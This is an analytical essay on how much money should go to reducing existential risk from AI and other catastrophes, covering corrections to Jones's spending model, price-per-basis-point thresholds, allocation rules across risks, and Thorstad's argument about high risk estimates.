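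The cause seems to be the length of the period. The model values life in years of consumption, and under its solution people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, but the equation includes only one year of that cost. Jones does spread the cost in his introduction, where he converts a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person into 5% to 10% of income a year over ten to twenty years, but the model omits this step. His August 2025 slides (Jones) repeat the equations and results, and in the abstract of the published chapter (Jones) he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

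Dividing the value of life by ten puts the cost and the benefit in the same units. With a ten-year period, this has exactly the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each published result holds at ten times the risk:

| Initial extinction risk | Best spending as published | Best spending after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | zero |
| 1% | 15.8% | zero |
| 5% | over 23% | 8.3% |
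| 10% | over 23% | 15.8% |

The exact break-even risk rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%, and the quick estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. By a rough calculation, well over half of the main simulations would now give zero spending.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leads to the same conclusion. At $10 million per life, reducing the risk to 340 million Americans by one basis point is worth $340 billion. On Jones's baseline curve, even the first basis point costs about $900 billion, based on annual US GDP of about $31 trillion.

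Even after the correction, AI safety spending is still worthwhile under some risk estimates. At Ord's 10% for unaligned AI, the corrected model gives the same recommended spending as Jones's original model did at 1%. However, Ord's figure can't be used directly, because it covers existential catastrophe over a century and the model covers extinction within ten years. It matters more whether safety spending is really as ineffective as the baseline assumes.

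### How much safety does a dollar buy?

The figure for the effectiveness of spending in Jones's model is not based on data, and neither is the 0.1 points in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Jones chose 50% as a round number in the middle of the possible range, and he writes in his slides that the argument from the value of life is "incomplete" until someone determines how effective the spending is.

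The baseline assumes that small budgets achieve quite little. Jones suggests in the slides that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which his curve implies would cut a 1% risk by only 1.1 basis points. If each basis point is worth $340 billion, the spending would have to cut the risk by about 3 basis points to be worthwhile. That is 3% of the risk, which seems achievable with $1 trillion, especially since the first projects that funders choose ought to be among the best. Spending $100 billion a year can therefore still be justified after the correction, but only by assuming that it is more effective than it is in the model.

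In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a later paper, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its systems more capable. In this model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% at full speed to 14%, or from 75% to 51%. These reductions are far larger than Jones's, but Gan, like Jones, has to assume how well safety research works.

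Gan's model does address one of Lashkari's objections, that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies build new systems, so part of their cost is the delay in AI's benefits. In Gan's model, moving computing power to safety delays progress only if it is taken from capability research rather than from customers.

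On Jones's curve, risk also never rises with spending, so the worst that safety spending can do is waste money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) disputes this. People who work on reducing AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and the commenter fears that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. If that is possible, a large budget could raise or lower risk, and the expected reduction is smaller than on Jones's curve.

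### Covid-19, asteroids and the climate

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to check his large numbers. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, he argues, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

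The comparison with Covid is suggestive at best. Jones himself says that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he draws only the looser lesson that it is easy to justify large sums to prevent deaths. The comparison also measures the sacrifice against the size of the danger instead of the number of deaths it prevented, which is what matters. Lashkari notes that Covid had a clear link to individual deaths and that people knew what they were giving up by taking precautions, while both the danger and the remedies are much vaguer for AI.

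The Yale economist Judith Chevalier points to another difference. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Preventing extinction also protects countries that paid nothing. Asteroid defence does too, so Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses it as a closer comparison. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to cut the ten-year risk of a collision fatal to its population by 1.2 in 100,000. This saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

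Americans may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, in which case Jones's value of life is too high. But Chevalier also suggests that the public may be bad at judging very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so low spending on asteroid defence does not prove that voters want it low. Lashkari compares AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. A rich country can therefore spend around 1% of its income on a long-term global danger, although the harm from climate change is more predictable.

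### What funders spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly from almost nothing. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The largest funder today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

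The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what each main funder expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $1.8 billion, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the money appears twice because funders give to one another, and many entries are guesses. The total is more than three times the 2025 figure and equals about 0.006% of US GDP. Jones's $100 billion a year would be about 55 times as much, and 1% of GDP about 170 times as much.

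These totals exclude spending by governments and AI companies, which could easily be larger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate of how much extra computing power its new monitoring uses. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, and one hundredth of that investment would be around $3 billion. It is debatable whether such spending belongs in the comparison, because monitoring may well help prevent a catastrophe, but companies also need it to stop their products from causing ordinary damage.

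It would be hard to spend $100 billion a year soon. Coefficient Giving says that its work is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, and spending $100 billion would take more than 600 grants of that size a year. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That money would go to all kinds of causes, and even the full amount would be less than half of Jones's $100 billion.

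*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), the forum post that set off the debate about doing harm, estimates an even larger gap. It puts global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The spending estimate is too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that in 2024, and the multiple relies on Jones's uncorrected results.

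Another commenter, Midtermist12, objects that $10 million per life is the wrong standard for donors who can give anywhere. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, so the same money could save about 2,000 times as many lives, and with much more certainty. Impatient_Longtermist agrees but replies that Jones is addressing American policymakers, who already use such values and count mainly American lives. This is a fair defence of the paper as advice to a government, but a philanthropist with a fixed budget still has to compare AI safety with malaria charities.

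## How should a limited fund be divided among risks and other causes?

A government can, in principle, raise taxes to pay for every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. A charitable foundation has a limited fund, so money it spends on one risk cannot go to another risk or to malaria. It has to find the best uses of its money, which is harder than finding uses worth their cost.

Advisers to such funders often compare projects by their price per basis point, the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Published figures range from about $1 million to sums far larger than all the money in the world. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about what money can achieve, but much of it arises because people use the phrase to mean different things.

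### Three prices for one basis point

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) says a price per basis point of risk removed can mean the value of the lives at stake, the cost of saving the same number of lives through global health charities, or the cost of the cheapest risk reduction a funder can buy. The table calculates all three for extinction, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, so each basis point removed saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

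| Meaning | Calculation | Price per basis point | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lives | 800,000 × $10 million | $8 trillion | Whether a reduction is worth having at all |
| Global health equivalent | 800,000 × $5,000 | $4 billion | Whether to give to existential risk or to global health |
| Going rate | Cost of the best available projects ÷ basis points removed | Very uncertain, perhaps $5 million to $1 billion | Which existential risk projects to fund |

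(The $10 million is the value of a life in Jones's model.)

A funder who approves any project that costs less than the value of the lives it would save will overpay, because almost every project passes that test. Suppose a hypothetical fund has $1 billion and receives two proposals, each of which needs the whole sum. One would reduce risk by ten basis points, at $100 million each, and the other by half a basis point, at a rate of $2 billion per basis point. Both cost far less than $8 trillion per basis point, and less than the global health equivalent. A fund that approved whichever proposal arrived first could get a twentieth of the risk reduction available for the same money.

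NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 or more to someone who works better with them, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so it would be silly to pay $6,000. NunoSempere suspects that confusion on this point has led people to overvalue projects that aim to protect the long-term future.

SoGive, which recommends charities to donors, met the same difficulty in *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* It applied its standard for global health charities, £5,000 per life, to people now alive and got £4 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk reduced. Counting every being that might ever live, up to 5 × 10^55 of them, raised the figure to £2.5 × 10^55, but all the money in the world probably comes to less than £10^14. SoGive tentatively settled on £750 million, or about $1 billion, the median of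 figures that various people had suggested online. That median is hard to interpret because some of those people had estimated the value of the future and others what a funder should pay for the next grant.

SoGive argued that donors need a threshold because they can save money for later years. If every project on offer this year is too expensive, it may be better to wait for cheaper ones, and a threshold helps donors decide what counts as too expensive. SoGive was replying to a commenter who asked why donors couldn't simply fund the most cost-effective project, then the next, until the money ran out.

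### NunoSempere's thresholds

SoGive later commissioned NunoSempere to find better thresholds. NunoSempere did the work several years ago and published it in July 2026, and some of the inputs now look old.

| Threshold | Median price per basis point | Mean | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money buys off all the risk | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | Fund enthusiastically if a project is cheaper |
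| Technical AI safety research | $26.7 million | $94 billion | Fund if a project is cheaper |
| The largest effort humanity could make | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | Reject if a project is more expensive |

The $5.4 million that NunoSempere quotes is a mean, while the $3 billion is a median. The medians are better for comparison because a few simulations in which AI safety research achieves almost nothing inflate its mean price to $94 billion.

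To get the lowest threshold, NunoSempere divides the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years. With $9 billion and Ord's one in six, for example:

$9 billion ÷ 1,667 basis points = $5.4 million.

The reasoning is that funders would gladly spend all their money to remove all the risk, so they should fund any risk reduction that costs no more per basis point than their total money divided by the total risk in basis points. This threshold is proportional to the money available, so it would triple if AI fortunes tripled the total.

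The middle threshold uses AI safety research as a benchmark because it can absorb a lot of money. NunoSempere assumes that the whole field has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that it consists of 300 to 10,000 people who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years on average. To take round numbers from within these ranges, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1 billion. If they removed 0.4 percentage points of risk, each basis point cost $25 million. The price in NunoSempere's model could be anywhere from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. In a note on the text, SoGive suspects that the field is smaller and has reduced risk by more, which would make each basis point cheaper, but also that each person costs more. (NunoSempere counts only the good the field has done, and it is debatable whether its net effect has been good.)

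A bigger problem is that this figure averages over everything the field has done, whereas a donor needs to know what the next basis point of risk reduction would cost. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, and suggests assuming that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses this assumption, with a default of 5% per doubling, which nobody has measured. Depending on the percentage, the work of about 1,100 researchers could reduce the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, which changes the average cost of a basis point by a factor of 100.

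The cost of removing each basis point of risk rises quickly as a field grows. Suppose AI risk is 10%, past effort cost $1 billion, and each doubling of total spending removes 5% of the remaining risk (the first two numbers are invented). The next $1 billion removes 50 basis points, at $20 million per basis point. The next two doublings cost $2 billion and $4 billion and remove 47.5 and about 45 basis points, at $42 million and $89 million each. A donor who relied on the field's historical average would greatly overestimate how much risk their money would remove.

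For the upper limit, NunoSempere imagines a much larger Manhattan Project that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 100% to zero. It employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each. Thirty million people at $60,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. NunoSempere concedes that a small donor doesn't strictly have to stay under this limit, since it is based on what humanity as a whole could do. But a project that costs more per basis point could never be scaled up to remove the whole risk, which is a sign of gross inefficiency. The limit would be higher for a smaller risk, since the same project would cost ten times as much per basis point if it removed a 10% chance of catastrophe.

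Even at the upper limit of $3.2 billion per basis point, a project saves people now alive for about $4,000 each, slightly less than the usual $5,000 in global health. So if its estimated effect is real, such a project could be about as good as the best malaria charities and still be a very poor choice among existential risk projects.

### Where the earlier figures came from

Many people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, think it should pay between $100 million and $1 billion to remove one basis point of existential risk. This range goes back to a forum post by Linch Zhang (2021), *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off…?* Zhang would fund projects at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate behind them was solid, and leaned towards funding urgent ones at $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly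 against funding the work itself but supported research and seed money, partly because richer funders might turn up later. Zhang would not fund projects at far above $10 billion per basis point.

A price like this limits how much is worth spending on any single risk. Zhang uses Ord's estimate for asteroids, about one in a million this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating that risk would be worth $1 million. For climate change, at ten basis points, the limit would be $1 billion. There may be other good reasons to work on these risks, such as preventing deaths and damage from disasters that humanity would survive.

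Zhang got the lowest figure by working backwards from one unnamed project that people had come to think was worth funding. A friend of Zhang's divided the available money by the remaining risk, much as NunoSempere did later, and got slightly smaller numbers. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off-the-cuff and that the true price was probably higher. Zhang also worried that others would build on the figures until they looked like independent evidence.

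Zhang's spending limits seem to have been reused as cost estimates. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished set of estimates that starts from Zhang's figures. The forecaster Eli Lifland put the cost of saving a present-day life through existential risk work at $125 to $1,250, which is exactly Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion per basis point divided by 800,000 lives, so Lifland's range may well be Zhang's in different units. But Zhang's figures were only about what funders should be willing to pay, and don't measure how much risk reduction anyone has bought.

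Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra mentioned this in an interview, and Zhang was puzzled that it was so far above what the organisation seemed to pay in practice. The figure was high because it came from a deliberately conservative estimate for research into faster responses to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy was looking for something that could absorb a great deal of money and still do more good than global health spending. Cotra thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. At $20 billion per basis point, saving each person now alive costs $25,000, about five times the cost at a good malaria charity, so the pathogen research does more good per dollar than the charity only if future people count for a lot.

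One of the figures on NunoSempere's list looks much too low. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing causes, and according to NunoSempere its default settings imply a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points:

$8 billion ÷ 60 = $133 million

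$20 billion ÷ 60 = $333 million

The published conversion is therefore about eighty times too low. The right price may be higher still, because Rethink Priorities measures effectiveness as a proportion of the risk. If the money removes 0.6% of a total risk of one in six, it buys only ten basis points, at $800 million to $2 billion each. The default settings describe a very large AI project with a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Any effect it does have is 30% likely to be harmful, and the 0.6% seems to exclude that possibility. Rethink Priorities meant these settings as an illustration, so none of these prices is suitable as a threshold. The error still matters for NunoSempere's list, because it makes a pessimistic model look like the most optimistic one there.

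### Malaria nets, hens and future people

To compare existential risk work with other causes, people have to decide whose lives count. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities (2023) takes a middle course and counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until our grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren die. Duffy imagines twelve ways a $100 million existential risk project might turn out, which differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the effect. Duffy compares them with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and with campaigns to free hens from cages.

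| Use of the money | Basis points per $1 billion | Price per basis point | Years of healthy life per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.2 | $5 billion | 13 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | | | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, hens count for little | | | 73 |
| Scenario 3 | 0.8 | $1.25 billion | 88 |
| Scenario 5 | 1.5 | $670 million | 200 |
| Scenario 7 | 7.2 | $140 million | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' own weights | | | 1,132 |

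Duffy treats causes within a factor of ten of each other as roughly equal because the estimates are so uncertain. Existential risk work is ten times as cost-effective as bed nets if reducing the risk by one basis point costs about $670 million. By that standard, a project that meets NunoSempere's middle threshold easily beats bed nets, even if only people born within the next few generations count. But if hens count for as much as Rethink Priorities thinks, only Duffy's most optimistic scenario, at under $2 million per basis point, beats the cage-free campaigns by a factor of ten. Someone who gives hens' welfare little weight would rank the causes quite differently.

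Duffy also considers donors who dislike the chance that their money will achieve nothing or do harm. Even a slight aversion makes a project worse than doing nothing if the project, when it has any effect, has a 45% chance of raising the risk it is meant to reduce. The aversion barely lowers the value of bed nets, because they are so reliable. Donors who particularly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, such as extinction, instead have a reason to favour existential risk work.

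If the distant future also counts, existential risk work has by far the highest expected value in Rethink Priorities' model, but the result is very unstable. Nearly all the value comes from rare simulations in which humanity survives for a very long time and settles other star systems. With 150,000 simulations, the average for a single project can be positive on one run and negative on the next, and it stabilizes only with billions of simulations. Rethink Priorities considers the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

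A fair comparison also counts effects on the distant future for every cause. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden argue that other interventions that affect population size can have equally large long-run effects. If they are right, preventing extinction could be as valuable as longtermists believe and still not be the best use of money.

Any current advantage of existential risk work may also shrink. In 2022 the newsletter Future Matters summarised a comparison in which Lifland found AI risk work about as cost-effective as animal welfare, counting present lives. Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that the best longtermist projects would become much less cost-effective as more money and people arrived. A large enough fund will eventually use up the cheapest opportunities in any field and then have to decide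 when to move on to the next.

### Where should the last dollar go?

Suppose an extra $1 million would remove 0.01 basis points of risk if a fund spent it on AI and 0.004 if it spent it on nuclear war. Moving $1 million from nuclear war to AI then makes the world safer at no extra cost. The fund should keep moving money until the next dollar removes the same amount of risk in both places, or until nuclear war has no money left to give up. If a fund of size B spends x on AI and y on nuclear war, and the risk removed is A(x) and N(y), the best split satisfies

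A′(x) = N′(y), where x + y = B.

Here A′(x) is the risk that one more dollar for AI would remove. Under this rule, called the equal-marginal rule, removing one more basis point of risk should cost the same wherever the fund spends money, and more wherever it spends none. That is why a fund needs to know the going rate.

The example below uses Ord's levels of risk, but the other numbers are invented. It assumes that spending can remove at most a fifth of each risk, with diminishing returns. Spending x removes a share 1 − e^(−x/k) of that fifth, so spending k removes about 63% of it.

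| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 10% | 0.1% |
| Removable part | 200 basis points | 2 basis points |
| Cost scale (k) | $20 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Initial rate of reduction, per $1 billion | 10 basis points | 4 basis points |
| Initial price per basis point | $100 million | $250 million |

AI is the better buy at first, so it gets all the money until its rate has fallen to the rate at which nuclear spending begins:

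10 × e^(−x/20) = 4, so x = 20 × ln 2.5 = 18.3.

Nuclear war therefore receives nothing until $18.3 billion has gone to AI. It then receives only about 2.4 cents of each additional dollar, because $0.5 billion would use up much of the opportunities to reduce that risk. With a fund of $30 billion, it would receive about $285 million.

In this example, the risk from AI is a hundred times as large as the risk from nuclear war, but the first dollar spent on AI does only two and a half times as much good. If the nuclear cost scale were $0.1 billion instead of $0.5 billion, spending on nuclear war would start by removing 20 basis points of risk per $1 billion, and nuclear war would get the first $69 million. Funders therefore need to know how quickly the good opportunities run out as well as how much risk can be removed.

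The spending on each curve also has to include money from other sources. If governments had already spent the first $0.5 billion on the nuclear opportunities, the next dollar there would reduce risk at a rate of only 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. The fund should then give everything to AI until it had spent $38 billion. A donor who ignored that earlier spending would start funding nuclear risk reduction much too early.

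The same rule can divide money between existential risk and global health. Counting only people now alive, bed nets do as much good per dollar as existential risk work that costs $4 billion per basis point of risk reduced. In this example, AI work reaches that cost after about $74 billion of spending, and nuclear work after about $1.4 billion. A donor with more than the two amounts combined should spend the rest on nets. However, these figures leave out the far more likely nuclear wars that humanity would survive, so a donor who cares mainly about deaths would give much more to nuclear work.

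### Why can't a society judge catastrophes one at a time?

The equal-marginal rule assumes that a fund spends too little to change how much people value the next dollar. That is true of a foundation but not of a country that gives up a large part of its income. Martin and Pindyck illustrate the difference with two catastrophes that will certainly happen at some future date unless prevented. Each would halve consumption, and people can prevent either by giving up 35% of their consumption both now and at that date.

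Preventing one of them alone is worth a sacrifice of 40%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But Martin and Pindyck assume that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, and measure the welfare of each period as −1 divided by consumption:

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
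| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one of the two risks is best, though preventing both is better than preventing neither. After paying for the first project, people would give up at most 33% of what they have left for the second, which costs 35%.

Martin and Pindyck sum this up as "benefits add, costs multiply", once both are in units of welfare. If w is the share of consumption that preventing a catastrophe is worth, τ is the share it costs, and η measures how strongly people dislike losses when they are poorer, then

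benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the benefits) ÷ (the product of 1 + K for each project).

If a society has already decided to prevent one catastrophe, and doing so has benefit B₁, preventing another is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. In the example, where η is 2, B₂/K₂ is only 1.24, below the required 1.67.

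Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also lead to the wrong set of projects. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one catastrophe costs a third of consumption to prevent and is worth half, while two others cost a fifth each and are worth three-eighths each. A society that can prevent only one should choose the expensive one, but a society that can prevent several should prevent only the two cheaper ones. Even when each project is small and worth doing on its own, it may not be worth doing them all. If each costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, a society should stop after 17 of them when η is 2, and after fewer when η is higher.

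The table gives Martin and Pindyck's rough calibration for seven catastrophes. Costs and benefits are permanent shares of consumption, and "yes" means the catastrophe belongs to the best set to prevent.

| Catastrophe | Expected number per century | Cost | Worth if η = 2 | Prevent? | Worth if η = 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2 | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
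| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 17 | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 14 | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

Each project is worth more than it costs when considered alone, but the best choice is to prevent five catastrophes if η is 2 and four if η is 4. That choice includes preventing a climate catastrophe if η is 4 but not if it is 2, because a climate catastrophe is rare but very severe, and a higher η gives more weight to severe losses. So two governments could agree on every probability and cost and still choose different projects because they use different values of η.

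The inputs are not very reliable. For example, Martin and Pindyck average published estimates for nuclear terrorism that differ by more than a factor of ten, and the 3% cost is their own guess. Their analysis includes neither nuclear war nor AI. They also treat catastrophes as losses of consumption that can happen repeatedly, and convert deaths into an equivalent loss, so we can learn little about extinction from their model.

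Their argument matters most at the scale of Jones's budgets, where AI safety alone might take 8% or 16% of GDP. A country that spent so much should require a higher ratio of benefit to cost from its next programme against pandemics. A foundation's spending hardly changes total consumption, so the simpler rule is good enough. A form of the equal-marginal rule also holds in Martin and Pindyck's model. When a society can choose how far to reduce each risk, and partial reductions are best, the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost should be the same for every risk. But that ratio should be above 1, and it rises as the society decides to prevent more.

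### What do AI safety leaders recommend?

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave their views on the danger and the best use of resources. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Respondents understood disempowerment differently. For example, one did not count a future in which people had handed control to AI systems that still respected human preferences.

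The survey also asked whether the community should direct more or less of its resources to each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, got the highest average score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and they favoured advocacy and policy. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

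Under the equal-marginal rule, people who are very worried about AI can still want slightly less work on misalignment. They can think that misaligned AI is the greatest danger and also that existing work has already taken the best opportunities. But the question was ambiguous. Some respondents probably wanted more of everything, while others assumed a fixed total and felt they had to cut something.

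The organisers compared the risk estimates and recommendations with people's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak. At −0.25, it explains about 6% of the variation and, with 59 people, just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The recommendations differed more clearly with timing. Respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. These comparisons don't establish whether people with higher risk estimates recommended a different division of resources, since timing could influence both answers.

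The group was also far from a random sample of experts. They were about to attend a small conference on existential risk. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had circulated essays arguing for more work on takeover by humans. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

In essays written for the conference, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money. If so, a grant's dollar cost doesn't account for the researchers' time it uses. Even a small grant may be a poor use of resources if it takes an experienced researcher away from better work, so a funder should ask what that person would otherwise have done with the year.

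## Does a higher risk always make prevention more valuable?

People who want more spending to reduce existential risk usually begin by arguing that the risk is high. This makes sense if only the 8 billion people now alive count. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth saves 160 million of them in expectation, while cutting a 1% risk by a tenth saves 8 million.

The argument can fail once we count future generations. A species that faces a 20% risk every century probably has only a few centuries left. If it escapes one catastrophe, another is likely to follow fairly soon, so it has less future to save than a species that faces a 1% risk. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for this reason that high estimates of existential risk can weaken the longtermist case for reducing it.

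### A constant risk cancels out

Thorstad starts with a model that Ord developed. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

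The future is therefore worth 4v if the risk is 20%, and 99v if it is 1%.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. So

gain = f × r × v/r = f × v.

The table shows this for a project that removes a tenth of the risk.

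| | r = 20% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 100v |
| Gain | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only v, whatever the risk was. If we hold the absolute reduction constant instead, a higher risk makes the reduction less valuable. Reducing risk by one basis point is worth 0.0005v when the risk is 20% and 0.01v when it is 1%, so a funder who cares about the whole future should pay twenty times as much for it at the lower risk.

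However, this result holds only if the higher estimate applies to every century. If this century's risk is r₁ and the risk in each later century is r, the gain is f × r₁ × v/r, which rises in proportion to r₁. Thorstad posted a version of the argument in 2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and a commenter pointed out that estimates like Ord's one in six cover only this century. Raising such an estimate makes prevention look less valuable only if the new evidence also suggests that later centuries will be more dangerous.

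### Growing value and lasting reductions

Assuming that every century has the same value is pessimistic, since future centuries could have more people with better lives. Thorstad also considers projects that reduce the risk permanently. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to a project that removes a tenth of the risk.

| Assumption | Formula for the gain | r = 20% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nth century is worth n × v | fv/r | 0.5v | 10v |
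| The nth century is worth n² × v | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 1,990v |
| The nth century is worth n³ × v | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | about 594,000v |
| Constant value, but risk falls in every century | fv/[(1 − f)r] | 0.56v | 11v |

All these gains are larger than before, but they are now much smaller when the risk is high than when it is low, because growth puts more of the value into distant centuries that a high-risk species will probably never reach. Lasting reductions also help less than one might expect. Cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every future century gains 45v, and eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries gains only 10v.

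Growth could be much faster at first and then level off. One of the 2022 commenters thinks a century could eventually be worth over a billion times as much as this one, because humanity uses so little of the sun's energy. Suppose, for illustration, that every century from the fourth onwards is worth a billion v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 51 million v at a constant risk of 20%, and about 97 million v at 1%. Prevention can therefore be astronomically valuable even if the risk stays high, although a lower risk still makes it more valuable.

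### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks that people who believe the risk is high can better defend the huge value of prevention by adopting the "time of perils" hypothesis, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power, and the risk will become very low if humanity survives this period.

In the simplest version, the danger lasts for this century only, and the risk in every later century is a much smaller r_low. Surviving this century is then worth v/r_low, so

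gain = f × r × v/r_low.

The current risk no longer cancels out, because the length of the future no longer depends on it. If r_low is 0.01% and the project removes a tenth of the current risk, the gain is 200v when that risk is 20% and 10v when it is 1%.

If the danger lasts for N centuries, the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r_low)/r_low.

The first part is never more than v. The second part is the value of reaching the safe period, and it depends on r × (1 − r)^(N−1). When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it this century, but humanity is less likely to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The expression rises with r until r = 1/N and then falls, as the table shows for the same project and an r_low of 0.01%.

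| Length of the dangerous period | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 50v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 9.9v | 47.5v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 9.6v | 41v | 82v |
| 20 centuries | 8.3v | 19v | 3v |

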